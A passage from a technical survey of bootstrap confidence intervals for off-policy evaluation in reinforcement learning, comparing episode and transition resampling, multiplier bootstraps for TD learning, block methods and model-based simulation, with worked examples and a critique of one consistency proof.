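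These tests used five random seeds, too few to measure coverage. A method with 70% coverage would cover the true value in all five runs 17% of the time. Kostrikov and Nachum warn that their remedies are "not fool-proof".

### Resampling whole episodes

*Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) starts with K independent episodes. It resamples these episodes, runs fitted Q-evaluation on each resample, and computes a reflected interval.

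They proved that this bootstrap is consistent for linear Q-functions under two main conditions. The first is that the features vary in every direction in the data, so that the regression has a unique solution. This is a milder form of overlap than the one Kostrikov and Nachum need, because a correct linear function can extrapolate to actions missing from the data. The second is policy completeness, which requires the function class, the set of functions the regression can choose from, to contain the reward function. For every function in the class, the class must also contain the function that gives its expected value at the next step under the target policy.

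Under the same conditions, the variance of fitted Q-evaluation reaches the Cramér–Rao bound in large samples. No unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance, so the intervals are about as narrow as they can be without losing coverage.

Repeating all H regressions for every resample is slow when there are many episodes, so Hao and colleagues also tried a subsampled version. It picks s of the K episodes without replacement, draws K episodes with replacement from those s, and compares the estimate from the draw with the estimate from the s episodes. Drawing K episodes keeps the spread at the right scale, while each regression processes at most s distinct episodes, or 100 if K = 10,000 and s = √K. They considered values of s above √K relatively safe.

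In Cliff Walking, an agent crosses a grid next to a cliff, losing 1 for each step and 50 for a fall. Hao and colleagues added random movement and computed 90% intervals. Coverage was too low with ten episodes but approached 90% with more. They recommend more than 50 episodes. The intervals were almost as narrow as those from the true error distribution, and much narrower than the concentration bounds of Thomas and colleagues. In Mountain Car, a linear function with 400 features also gave good coverage, with much narrower intervals than a concentration inequality.

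The last test used a neural network and a simulator of sepsis treatment. Hao and colleagues evaluated two policies on the same resamples, so they could also estimate the correlation between the errors of the two estimates, which is useful for comparing treatments. If each estimate has a standard error of 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of only 0.45. Hao and colleagues plotted joint confidence regions for 100, 300 and 500 episodes but gave no coverage rates for this test.

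### What dependence within an episode does to the width

Hao and colleagues object to resampling transitions because transitions from the same episode depend on each other. But the interval can be right even when states are dependent, as long as the regression errors are uncorrelated.

Suppose the robot now searches exactly four times a day. Each search finds 1 or 3 cans with equal probability, and the robot observes nothing that would help predict which. Without discounting, fitted Q-evaluation estimates a day's value as four times the average number of cans per search. The true value is 8. After 25 days there are 100 searches, and the standard error depends on how the searches within a day are related:

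| Searches within a day | True standard error | Resampling days | Resampling searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.4 | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| All find 3 on busy days, all find 1 on quiet days | 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.4 |
| Two find 3 and two find 1, in random order | 0 | 0 | about 0.4 |

Single searches look the same in all three cases, so resampling them always gives about the same standard error. Resampling days keeps each day's total, so it gives the right standard error in each case. With busy and quiet days, a nominal 95% interval from resampled searches would cover the true value only about 67% of the time.

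If the state contains everything relevant and the function class is complete, the errors behave as in the first row. The proof by Hao and colleagues shows why. Apart from terms that vanish in large samples, the error of the estimate is a weighted sum, over all transitions, of

Q(s, a) − [r + V(s′)],

where Q and V are the true functions for the relevant number of remaining steps. By the Bellman equation, this difference has mean zero given the state, the action and everything that happened before. An error early in the episode therefore doesn't help predict whether later errors will be positive or negative, and the covariance between any two transitions is zero. The variance of the sum is then just the sum of the variances, which resampling transitions reproduces.

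Su and colleagues proved a similar result for estimated transition probabilities. In large samples, the errors for different states and actions are uncorrelated, and their variances follow the formula for independent draws. Under the paper's conditions, this holds even when the behaviour policy depends on the whole history.

Resampling transitions is therefore harmless in large samples if the transitions are independent draws, or if the regression errors have mean zero given the state, the action and the past. It can fail when the state leaves out a common influence, such as whether the day is busy. It can also fail when the function class is too simple. If the robot's only feature is a constant, fitted Q-evaluation of the cautious policy, with the usual discount, converges to 3.57 for both battery levels, as TD learning did. The regression targets are then on average 1.3 above the estimate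 on a full battery and 2.6 below it on a low one. Every complete episode includes both levels, so these errors partly cancel. Resampling transitions loses the cancellation and makes the standard error 38% too large. (TD learning raises the same question about correlated errors.)

Resampling transitions can also understate the uncertainty that comes from starting states. Suppose the robot can see whether the day is busy. The number of cans is then predictable, and the only uncertainty is how often days are busy. With 25 days, the estimated value still has a standard error of 0.8. But if each search is stored with a copy of its day's starting state, as in Kostrikov and Nachum's format, resampling the 100 records gives a standard error of 0.4, because it counts each day four times. Kostrikov and Nachum avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that records are independent, while Hao and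 colleagues assume that the distribution of starting states is known.

### Evidence from experiments

Hao and colleagues compared resampling episodes with resampling transitions in Cliff Walking and Taxi. In Cliff Walking, the 90% interval from the true error distribution had a width of 0.70. Resampling episodes gave 0.66, and resampling transitions gave 0.94. In Taxi, the corresponding widths were 1.33, 1.28 and 2.08. Hao and colleagues say these tests used millions of episodes, and conclude that resampling transitions is inconsistent.

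That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their proof, and the reported numbers don't fit such a large sample. A width of 0.70 implies a standard error of about 0.21. With a million episodes, the error contributed by a single episode would need a standard deviation of about 210, but the average return in this task is about −20. The tests probably used far fewer episodes, so they are weak evidence about what happens in the limit.

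Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with their own version of Cliff Walking. The table shows the coverage and average width of 95% intervals when the target policy itself collected the data, based on 100 datasets of each size:

| Number of episodes | Resampling episodes | Resampling transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88%, width 20.1 | 100%, width 117.3 |
| 50 | 95%, width 10.0 | 97%, width 26.7 |
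| 100 | 94%, width 7.3 | 96%, width 8.4 |
| 500 | 95%, width 3.3 | 94%, width 3.2 |

The difference is large in small samples and disappears by 500 episodes. In a simpler task with two states and ten steps, resampling transitions gave intervals only 13% wider than resampling whole episodes did at 50 episodes, and equally wide at 1,000. These results agree with the theory for finite tables, in which both schemes have the same limit.

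The extra width in small samples probably comes from broken paths. If a resampled episode contains the agent's arrival in a square, it also contains its departure. Resampling transitions can keep the arrival and lose the departure, or keep only a move in which the agent bumped into a wall and stayed where it was. Under the estimated policy, the agent is then stuck in that square and loses 1 at every step.

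### The cost of keeping episodes whole

When one resamples episodes, the effective sample size is the number of episodes, however long they are. Ten episodes of 1,000 steps contain 10,000 transitions but only ten units to resample. With so few units, the intervals tend to be too narrow for the reasons Hesterberg gave for small samples, which is consistent with the 88% coverage in the table. With a single episode, the interval has zero width.

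Resampling transitions isn't the better choice in such cases, even though there are more of them to resample. With ten episodes, Wang and colleagues got 100% coverage from this method only because its intervals were nearly six times as wide as those from resampling episodes. Both methods do worse when the data come from a different behaviour policy. In Cliff Walking with 50 episodes from a policy that sometimes acted at random, resampling episodes gave 93% coverage with an average width of 944, and resampling transitions gave 99% with an average width of 2,370. With 1,000 episodes, both widths were about 2.5.

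Resampling whole episodes is safer when there are many of them, because it also protects against unobserved influences and correlated regression errors. With a few long episodes, resampling transitions is defensible only if the state is complete, the function class is adequate and the data contain enough visits to each relevant state and action.

### Function classes that cannot represent the value

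For the robot with one constant feature, resampling episodes corrects the width of the interval but not its position, because every resample shares the same error. Such errors can occur even when the function class contains the true Q-function. Each regression after the first uses targets computed from an earlier estimate, which is always slightly wrong. If the function that best predicts those targets lies outside the class, the regression adds an error of its own, which later regressions can amplify. Policy completeness guarantees that the class contains this function. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*, cite a proof that without policy completeness, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially, unless there is a limit on how much more often the target policy visits any state and action than the data do.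 Even two normal distributions with the same spread and slightly different means violate this limit, because the ratio of their densities has no upper bound.

Zhang and colleagues extended the consistency proof for resampled episodes to smooth nonlinear functions, still assuming policy completeness. They also proved consistency for a multiplier bootstrap that gives each episode a random weight. Their theorem requires a unique best set of parameters, which an ordinary neural network doesn't have, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the network that Hao and colleagues used for sepsis treatment, although Zhang and colleagues present their theory as applicable to neural networks.

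## Randomly reweighted TD learning, and the dispute over its validity

Fitted Q-evaluation needs all the data at once, and its bootstrap repeats every regression for every resample. TD learning uses each transition when it arrives and can then discard it. In *Online Bootstrap Inference For Policy Evaluation In Reinforcement Learning*, Ramprasad, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed a bootstrap that does the same, so an agent can update its confidence intervals without storing its experience. Ramprasad and colleagues (2023) published the method in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* with a proof that it is consistent for data from a Markov chain, but later papers disagree about whether it is.

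### TD learning as linear stochastic approximation

Stochastic approximation is a way of solving an equation from noisy observations of it. In the linear case the equation is Āθ = b̄, where the matrix Ā and the vector b̄ are unknown averages. At step t the algorithm observes a random matrix Aₜ and a random vector bₜ, whose long-run averages are Ā and b̄, and makes the update

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − αₜ(Aₜθₜ₋₁ − bₜ).

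TD learning with linear features has this form. If φ(s) is the feature vector of state s, a transition from s to s′ with reward r gives Aₜ = φ(s)[φ(s) − γφ(s′)]ᵀ and bₜ = rφ(s). The update is then the step size times the TD error times the features, as before. The solution θ* is the weight vector that TD learning converges to, which was also the target of UCLS. Q-learning has a maximum in its learning target, so its equation is nonlinear and this theory does not cover it.

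The latest estimate θₜ stays noisy for a long time, so Ramprasad and colleagues use the average of all estimates so far, θ̄ₜ, a technique called Polyak–Ruppert averaging. The step size shrinks as α₀/t^η, with η between ½ and 1. These steps are large enough to move the estimate away from a bad starting point, and averaging removes most of the noise they cause. The error of the average shrinks like 1/√t and becomes approximately normal. White and White also averaged past estimates, but their estimates could keep changing along with the policy. Here the policy is fixed and the estimates converge, so the average estimates a fixed value.

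The consistency theorem assumes that the transitions come from a single Markov chain whose dependence on its starting state decays exponentially. It also assumes that the features and rewards are bounded, that the equation has a unique solution that the average update moves towards, and that the step sizes shrink as described. It does not assume that the features can represent the value function.

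### Parallel copies with random weights

The variance of the limiting normal distribution depends on how the noise at one step is related to the noise at later steps. Ramprasad and colleagues saw no straightforward way to estimate this variance, so they used a multiplier bootstrap. The agent runs B copies of the learner alongside the original, and after every transition it does the following:

1. The original learner makes its usual TD update and updates its running average.
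2. For each copy, the agent draws a random weight W with mean 1 and variance 1, independently of the data and of all other weights.
3. Each copy computes the TD error from its own estimates and makes its update with the step size multiplied by W.
4. Each copy updates its own running average.

The spread of the copies' averages around the original average serves as an approximation to the spread of the original average around θ*.

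Suppose the can-collecting robot keeps its estimates in a table, and searching with a full battery gives a TD error of 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the original estimate of V(full) rises from 3 to 3.08. A copy with the same estimates stays at 3 if its weight is 0 and moves to 3.16 if its weight is 2. Over many transitions each copy emphasizes a different part of the experience, much as a resample contains some transitions twice and leaves others out. Each copy also has its own learning target, as in Bootstrapped DQN.

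The memory this takes depends on B and the number of features but not on how long the agent runs. Ramprasad and colleagues use the copies to compute a percentile interval and an interval that extends 1.96 standard deviations of the copies' value estimates to either side of the original estimate.

### Coverage in FrozenLake and other experiments

The main test used 8 × 8 FrozenLake, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for crossing the grid to the goal. Ramprasad and colleagues evaluated a nearly optimal policy with 200 copies and η = ¾. Since their theory requires a chain that never ends, they joined the episodes into one long trajectory. They calculated the starting state's true value from the transition probabilities and ran the experiment 200 times, with 2,000 episodes per run. Coverage of nominal 95% intervals reached about 95% after roughly 1,000 episodes. A bootstrap that stored the data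 and resampled whole episodes did equally well. Coverage was not very sensitive to the step size.

With 200 repetitions, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Ramprasad and colleagues also report that the coverage error shrank at a rate of 1/t or faster, which is hard to establish with a standard error that large.

They tested off-policy evaluation in a random environment with 50 states and 5 actions. Ordinary TD learning can diverge when the data come from another policy, so they used gradient TD learning, which weights each transition by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities and keeps a second weight vector to stabilize the first. The two updates together are a linear stochastic approximation, so the same bootstrap applies. Over 200 runs, its intervals had about the same coverage and width as those from a bootstrap with stored data and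 from an earlier method that computes its estimates from all the data at once.

One test used 512 features from the last hidden layer of a DQN trained on the Atari game Pong, with intervals computed over 100 episodes. Another evaluated a policy in a simulator of sepsis treatment over 20,000 episodes. The intervals narrowed with more data, but the true value was unknown in both tests, so the results give no evidence about coverage.

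Anyone reproducing the experiments should check the range of the weights, which is probably misprinted. In their June 2022 manuscript, Ramprasad and colleagues describe the weights as uniform between 1 − 1/√3 and 1 + 1/√3, with variance 1. But the variance of a uniform distribution is its squared width divided by 12, which here is 1/9. Intervals from such weights would be three times too narrow, and their coverage would be about 49%. The measured coverage was near 95%, so the intended range was probably 1 ± √3, which does have variance 1. About a fifth of the weights in that range are negative, and a negative weight moves a copy away from its learning target. Weights that are 0 or 2 with equal probability also have mean 1 and variance 1, and are never negative.

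### Ordinary variance and long-run variance

The noise at step t is εₜ = Aₜθ* − bₜ. Apart from its sign, it is the TD error that the agent would observe at the solution, multiplied by the features. Ramprasad and colleagues show that, up to terms that vanish in large samples,

√t (θ̄ₜ − θ*) = −Ā⁻¹ (1/√t) Σ εᵢ,

and that for a copy with average θ̂ₜ,

√t (θ̂ₜ − θ̄ₜ) = −Ā⁻¹ (1/√t) Σ (Wᵢ − 1) εᵢ.

The bootstrap works if the two sums have the same distribution in the limit. Suppose there is a single feature, so that εᵢ is a number, and let r(k) be the covariance between noise terms k steps apart. The variance of the first sum, including the factor 1/√t, approaches

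r(0) + 2[r(1) + r(2) + r(3) + …].

This is the long-run variance. In the second sum, the data are fixed and only the weights vary. Because the weights are independent, (Wᵢ − 1)(Wⱼ − 1) has mean zero whenever i and j differ, so the cross terms drop out. This leaves the average of εᵢ², which approaches r(0), the ordinary variance. The result omits the covariances no matter how many copies the agent uses or how long it runs.

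A small example shows how much this can matter. An agent moves between a poor state, where the reward is 0 per step, and a rich state, where it is 1. At each step the agent stays in its current state with probability 0.9. The discount factor is 0.8, and the only feature is a constant. TD learning then converges to the average reward divided by 1 − γ, or 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, while the true values are 1.11 for the poor state and 3.89 for the rich one.

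At the solution, the TD error is always 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 − 2.5 = 0.5 in the rich state and −0.5 in the poor state. The agent stays in a state for ten steps on average, so errors of the same sign come in long runs. The ordinary variance of the errors is 0.25, and errors k steps apart have covariance 0.25 × 0.8ᵏ. (This 0.8 is 0.9 − 0.1, not the discount factor.) The long-run variance is therefore 0.25 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 2.25, nine times the ordinary variance.

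After 10,000 steps the estimate has a true standard error of 0.075, but the copies' averages have a standard deviation of 0.025. A nominal 95% interval therefore extends 0.05 to either side instead of 0.15, and it contains the true value, 2.5, only 49% of the time. More data make the interval narrower without improving its coverage.

In general, if the agent stays with probability p, the long-run variance is p/(1 − p) times the ordinary variance. Coverage is 89% for p = 0.6 and 16% for p = 0.99. If the agent usually switches states, the errors alternate in sign and partly cancel, so the bootstrap intervals are too wide, by a factor of three for p = 0.1.

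This example meets all three of Ramprasad and colleagues' conditions, so there must be an error in the proof of their theorem. They split each noise term into two parts. The first part is unpredictable from the past. The second has the form uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁, so in the sum for the original estimate almost everything cancels:

(u₁ − u₂) + (u₂ − u₃) + (u₃ − u₄) = u₁ − u₄.

They also drop the second part from the bootstrap sum for the same reason, but there each term has its own random weight, so the terms don't cancel. For example, if the values of W − 1 are −1, 1 and −1, the sum is −u₁ + 2u₂ − 2u₃ + u₄. Over many steps, this part affects the variance as much as the part they kept.

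### Conflicting accounts of the method

Liu, Chen and Shang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with Stochastic Gradient Methods under φ-mixing Data*, examine a simple case in which a learner estimates the mean of a sequence Y₁, Y₂, … with the update θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + αₜ(Yₜ − θₜ₋₁). Each observation may depend only on its immediate neighbours. They prove that the average estimate, multiplied by √t, has variance r(0) + 2r(1) in the limit, where r(k) is the covariance between observations k steps apart, while the bootstrap with independent weights gives r(0).

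Liu and colleagues write that the observations in their example are "neither independent nor necessarily Markovian", and conclude that the example lies outside Ramprasad and colleagues' conditions, so they do not present it as a counterexample to the theorem about Markov chains. But *Statistical inference for Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (Samsonov, Moulines and colleagues, 2025) cites the same proposition as proof that the procedure is inconsistent for Markov chains. A year earlier, *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Linear Stochastic Approximation* (Samsonov, Moulines and colleagues, 2024) had cited Ramprasad and colleagues' result without objection. *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (Peng and Zhang, 2026), however, describes the bootstrap's validity under Markovian sampling as established.

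The following example shows that Liu and colleagues' proposition can apply to a function of a Markov chain. Let e₁, e₂, … be independent fair coin flips with values 1 and −1, and let Yₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁. Neighbouring observations share a flip, and observations further apart share none, so the proposition applies. The sequence Y is not itself a Markov chain. If Yₜ is 0, the next value can be 2 only if eₜ was −1, and Yₜ₋₁ can reveal whether it was. But the pair (eₜ, eₜ₊₁) is a Markov chain, because the next pair consists of eₜ₊₁ and a new flip, and Yₜ is a function of this pair.

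Ramprasad and colleagues require only that the observations are functions of a Markov chain. The chain of pairs has four states, and its state after two steps is independent of its starting state. The observations are bounded and the update has the required form, so all three conditions hold. Since r(0) = 2 and r(1) = 1, the true variance is 4 but the bootstrap variance is 2, so a nominal 95% interval has only 83% coverage. The learner is a TD learner with Yₜ as the reward, a constant feature and a discount factor of 0. Another discount factor would not change the noise.

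Samsonov and colleagues are therefore right that the procedure is inconsistent under the conditions of the original theorem. Liu and colleagues' proposition supports this conclusion, although their text contradicts it.

### Features that represent the value function exactly

Peng and Zhang nevertheless use the bootstrap in a setting where it works, a table with a separate entry for every state. The solution θ* is then the true value function V, and the TD error at the solution is r + γV(s′) − V(s). Like the regression errors in fitted Q-evaluation with an adequate function class, this error has mean zero given the past, so every covariance r(k) with k ≥ 1 is zero. The long-run variance therefore equals the ordinary variance, so independent weights are enough.

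In the two-state example with a table of values, the TD error in the rich state is 0.22 when the agent stays and −2 when it leaves. These errors average to zero because the agent stays nine times as often as it leaves. The agent still spends long periods in the rich state, but the values in the table already account for that, so only the TD errors count as noise.

The same argument applies to any features that can represent the value function exactly. Giving each transition its own weight is the online counterpart of resampling individual transitions.

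The failure sets in gradually as the features get worse. Suppose the two-state agent has one feature, which equals 1 in the poor state and c in the rich state. With c = 3.5, the feature is proportional to the true values. The table shows the limits of TD learning for other choices of c, and how often a nominal 95% interval would contain those limits in large samples:

| c | Limit for the poor state | Limit for the rich state | Coverage of the limit |
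|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 49% |
| 2 | 1.85 | 3.70 | 71% |
| 3 | 1.29 | 3.88 | 93% |
| 3.5 | 1.11 | 3.89 | 95% |

A small misfit therefore does little harm here, but it would do more in an environment where the agent spends more time in regions that the features represent poorly.

Ramprasad and colleagues discuss inexact features only in terms of what the interval estimates. They state that it then covers the value function to which TD learning converges. They cite a bound showing that this function's root mean square error, averaged over the states the policy visits, is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times that of the best approximation the features allow, a factor of 1.7 for γ = 0.8 and 7.1 for γ = 0.99. But inexact features also make the noise predictable, so the interval can miss even the function to which TD learning converges far too often.

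Ramprasad and colleagues' experiments could hardly have exposed the problem. They do not say which features they used in FrozenLake, but the intervals covered a true value at the right rate, so the features must have represented that value closely. In the 50-state environment, they started from a value function that the features represented exactly and derived the rewards from it. The features for Pong came from a network trained for another purpose and are probably inexact, but they could not measure coverage there. A user with a stored trajectory can test for the problem by computing the TD errors at the final estimate, multiplying them by the features, and checking whether the products are correlated over time.

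### Blocks of consecutive estimates

The remedy is to give neighbouring noise terms the same weight. If a copy in the two-state example kept each weight for ten steps before drawing a new one, products of noise terms within each group of ten would contribute to the bootstrap variance, raising it from one to about 5.4 times the ordinary variance. With groups of 100 steps, the factor would be 8.6, close to the correct value of nine.

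Samsonov and colleagues' 2025 method applies this idea to the estimates themselves and needs no reweighted copies. It works as follows for the value of one state.

1. Run ordinary TD learning for n steps and record the successive estimates of the value.
2. Average every run of b consecutive estimates. The runs overlap, as in White and White's moving block bootstrap, and there are n − b + 1 of them.
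3. Subtract the overall average from each block average, multiply each difference by an independent standard normal weight, and add up the results.
4. Multiply the sum by √b/√(n − b + 1). Its distribution over the random weights approximates that of √n times the error of the overall average.

Given the data, the result of step 4 is exactly normal, with variance

σ̂² = b/(n − b + 1) × Σ (block average − overall average)².

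Drawing the weights is unnecessary because the 95% interval is the overall average ± 1.96σ̂/√n. Simulation specialists call σ̂² the overlapping batch means estimator. It includes the covariances because each block average combines the noise terms from its block.

The blocks must be long enough to outlast both the dependence in the environment and the dependence between TD estimates, since successive estimates differ by only one small update. When the step size shrinks as 1/t^η, an estimate takes on the order of t^η steps to lose most of its dependence on an earlier one. But longer blocks mean fewer blocks, which makes the variance estimate noisier. Choosing the step size also involves a compromise, because the normal approximation is best for η = ¾, while the variance estimate is best for η near ½.

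Samsonov and colleagues balance these effects with η = 3/5 and b = n^(4/5). They prove that the bootstrap distribution then differs from the true one by at most a constant times n^(−1/10), ignoring logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − 1/n. This was the first finite-sample error bound for a bootstrap in stochastic approximation with Markov noise.

The guarantee is weak in practice. After a million steps, n^(−1/10) is 0.25 before multiplying by the constant. With an error that large, a one-sided 95% bound might hold only 70% of the time, and reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 10¹³ steps. Actual errors may be much smaller, because the guarantee gives only an upper limit. But the recommended block length at a million steps is about 63,000, so only about 16 blocks fit without overlap. A variance estimated from 16 independent values has a standard error of more than a third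 of the true variance, and overlapping the blocks improves on this only slightly.

The method is also somewhat less convenient. The user has to decide in advance how long to run the learner, because the step sizes and the block length depend on n. The agent must also keep at least the last b estimates of each value that needs an interval.

Liu and colleagues proposed a different block method, which divides the data into blocks of increasing length and runs two learners on alternate blocks. Each learner makes one update per block it uses, based on the block's average gradient. Because each learner skips every other block, the blocks it uses are nearly independent. Running the bootstrap on the same blocks then accounts for the correlations. They prove that the bootstrap is consistent, but only for learners that minimize a loss function. The proof does not directly cover TD, because TD updates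 are not in general the gradient of any loss.

### Independent transitions

Independent weights also work if the transitions are independent, even when the features are poor. In the two-state example, if the agent drew a fresh starting state for every transition, the TD errors would still be 0.5 and −0.5, but they would no longer come in runs. The long-run variance would be 0.25, and coverage would approach 95%.

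The 2024 paper by Samsonov and colleagues covers this case. They run TD learning for n steps, discard those estimates, and average the estimates from the next n steps, running the reweighted copies over the same steps. They prove that with step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the error of the bootstrap distribution is at most of order n^(−1/4), again ignoring logarithmic factors. When n is a million, n^(−1/4) is about 0.03, and the corresponding term for the block method is 0.25.

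They also checked the accuracy of the normal approximation behind this result in a random environment with ten states and a table of values. They simulated about 6.5 million learners at each sample size, up to 1.6 million steps. The error appeared to shrink like n^(−1/4) and no faster. This is much slower than the rate that Ramprasad and colleagues reported for FrozenLake, although one experiment measured coverage for a single state and the other measured the combined error over all states.

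Independent transitions usually require a simulator that can start from any state. Shuffling the record of one long run does not make its transitions independent. If the two-state agent happened to spend 55% of its time in the rich state, the average reward in its record is 0.55 in any order, so shuffling gives no information about how unusual that percentage is.

### Intervals for the distribution of returns

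Two policies with the same value can carry very different risks. Peng and Zhang therefore extended the reweighting bootstrap from the expected return to the whole distribution of returns. Their learner stores a distribution of returns for each state. After a transition with reward r, it takes the next state's distribution, multiplies every return in it by γ and adds r, then mixes the result into the current state's distribution.

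Under the cautious policy, for example, the can-collecting robot's return from a low battery is always 1. If it finds 3 cans on a full battery and the battery drops to low, the return is 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8. With a step size of 0.1, the new distribution for a full battery is 90% the old distribution and 10% a return of exactly 3.8. A copy with a weight of 2 would mix in 20%, and a copy with a weight of 0 would keep its old distribution. Peng and Zhang use only these two weights, each with probability ½.

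They prove that the bootstrap is consistent for a fixed policy with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, using data from a single run. Their proof avoids the original proof's error because every state has its own unrestricted distribution. The distributional Bellman equation then implies that the noise in each update has mean zero given the current state. The result would not automatically carry over to a learner that describes states by a few features.

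In large samples, the theorem gives valid reflected intervals for quantities that change smoothly with the distribution, such as the variance of the return and, under a mild condition, the average of the worst 5% of returns. Quantiles such as the median are harder, because a small change in the distribution can move a quantile a long way if few returns lie near it. For quantiles, Peng and Zhang require step sizes with η between 3/5 and 3/4, and returns with a continuous, bounded density. The can-collecting robot does not meet the density requirement, because it collects whole numbers of cans and so its possible returns are separate points.

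## Simulating new data from an estimated model: the RiverSwim study of 2026

The block method for TD learning needs a very long run, and resampling whole episodes needs many episodes, so neither suits a robot that has made a single run of a few hundred steps. For such a run, Su and colleagues estimate the process that produced it and simulate new runs from the estimate. Each simulated step starts in the state where the previous one ended, so the simulated runs have the same kind of dependence between steps as the original.

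Hanna and colleagues' model-based bootstrap simulates the target policy in models fitted to resampled episodes. Su and colleagues instead simulate the behaviour policy to generate whole new datasets, without any resampling, and then compute the target policy's value from each dataset.

### The procedure

The method applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that the rewards are known. The data consist of K episodes of T steps each, and K may be 1.

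1. For every state and action, count how often each next state followed. The proportions are the estimated transition probabilities.
2. For every state, compute how often the agent took each action. These proportions are the estimated behaviour policy.
3. Simulate K episodes of T steps, using both estimates and the start states that were actually observed.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities again, from the simulated data.
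5. Solve the Bellman equation for the target policy with these new probabilities.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for example 1,000 times, and form a percentile or reflected interval from the resulting values.

Suppose the can-collecting robot's record contains 100 searches on a full battery, and the battery was still full after 54 of them. If p is the probability of staying full, the cautious policy's value is

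V(full) = (2.8 − 0.8p)/(1 − 0.8p),

so the estimate is 4.17. One simulated record might contain 98 such searches, 49 of which leave the battery full, and give a value of 4. Another might contain 105 searches, with the battery staying full after 63, and give 4.46. The number of searches varies too, because it depends on how the simulated episodes unfold.

Step 3 copies the start states because the process that resets the environment between episodes may depend on the past, and there may not be enough data to model it.

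### How errors in the transition probabilities affect the value

With several states, the Bellman equation becomes a set of linear equations, whose solution is

V = (I − γΠM)⁻¹ g.

Each row of M gives the probabilities of the next states for one state-action pair. Π averages these rows over the target policy's actions, so ΠM gives the probabilities of moving from state to state under that policy. The vector g contains the expected immediate reward in each state, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γΠM + (γΠM)² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s.

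If the estimated matrix is M + H, the error in the value is, apart from terms that vanish faster as data accumulate,

γ (I − γΠM)⁻¹ Π H V.

The rightmost product, HV, is the error in the predicted value of the next state, for every state and action. Π weights these errors by how often the target policy takes each action, and the inverse sums them over all discounted visits. An error in the transition probabilities therefore doesn't affect the estimated value if the possible next states are equally valuable, or if the target policy never takes the action or never reaches the state.

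Suppose the estimate of p for the robot is 0.1 too high. A full battery is worth 3 more than a low one, so the predicted value of the next state is 0.3 too high, or 0.24 after discounting. The expected number of discounted visits to the full-battery state is 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67, so the formula gives an error of 0.24 × 1.67 = 0.4 in V(full). The exact error is 0.46. If the estimate is 0.1 too low, the formula gives −0.4, but the exact error is −0.35. The bootstrap includes this asymmetry because it solves the full equation each time.

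Because the errors for different states and actions are uncorrelated in large samples, their contributions to the variance add up:

Var V̂(s) ≈ (γ²/n) Σ d(s, s′)² π(a|s′)² σ²(s′, a)/p(s′, a).

The sum is over all states s′ and actions a, and n is the number of transitions. In each term, d(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s, π(a|s′) is the target policy's probability of taking action a in s′, σ²(s′, a) is the variance of the next state's value, and p(s′, a) is the share of the data with that state and action. Poor overlap enters the formula through p(s′, a), because a small share makes the term large.

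This variance also gives an interval without any simulation. Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, derived such variances for a fixed behaviour policy, with an extra term for estimated rewards. Their work later appeared in *Operations Research* as *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The normal-approximation interval replaces every unknown in the formula with its estimate and extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimated value, or 1.645 for a 90% interval. (The theorem in the 2019 version omits the factor γ², although the proof includes the γ it comes from.)

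### What the theorem assumes

Su and colleagues proved that the bootstrap is consistent for the transition probabilities, and therefore for the V and Q of any fixed target policy, since these depend smoothly on the probabilities. The result also covers the best policy's value if no actions tie for best. It holds both for a single run of increasing length and for an increasing number of fixed-length episodes. To prove the episodic case, they join the episodes into a single run by inserting an artificial reset action between them.

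They make three main assumptions about the data.

- **Regular returns.** The agent keeps returning to every state and action. The expected wait before the i-th return may grow with i, but only more slowly than i itself.
- **Forgetting.** Changing the state and action at one step has less and less effect on what happens later, and the total effect over all later steps stays below a fixed limit.
- **Positive shares.** In the long run, every state and action makes up a stable share of all steps, and that share is greater than zero.

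Another technical condition is that, in at least one state, some action can leave the environment in that same state. This rules out records that cycle through the states with a fixed period.

The behaviour policy may change over time and depend on more than the current state. The assumptions can hold for a robot that goes home after three disappointing searches in a row, or for any agent that looks back over a fixed number of steps, provided that the influence of the environment's past also fades and the agent keeps visiting every state and action. They do not hold for a robot that chooses a corridor on its first day and stays with it forever.

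### Why the behaviour policy can depend on the past

The reason is easiest to see in the proof of an earlier result about transition probabilities, in *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, Banerjee and Klabjan, 2025). We can picture a stack of sealed envelopes for each pair of state and action, with each envelope containing a next state drawn in advance from the true probabilities. Whenever the agent takes that action in that state, it opens the next envelope in the stack and moves to the state written inside. The behaviour policy determines which stack the agent opens and when, but not what the envelopes contain. The first thousand envelopes in a stack are therefore a thousand independent draws, no matter how the agent decides when to open them.

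The number of times the agent tries an action in a given state can depend on the outcomes it observes, as with the robot that gives up on a corridor after two empty trips. This dependence isn't a problem in large samples if the agent regularly returns to each state and action and the influence of its past fades. The number of visits to each state and action, divided by its expected value, then approaches 1, so the estimate is nearly the same as one based on a fixed number of observations.

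This is also why the simulation can use a simple behaviour policy. Suppose an agent alternates between two actions in some state. The estimated policy chooses each with probability ½, so the simulated agent sometimes takes the same action three times in a row. But both agents take each action about half the time, and in the limit the variance depends on the behaviour policy only through these shares. In small samples, the bootstrap can fail to reproduce a bias caused by the real agent's reactions to bad luck, because the simulated agent doesn't react in the same way.

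### When exploration dies out

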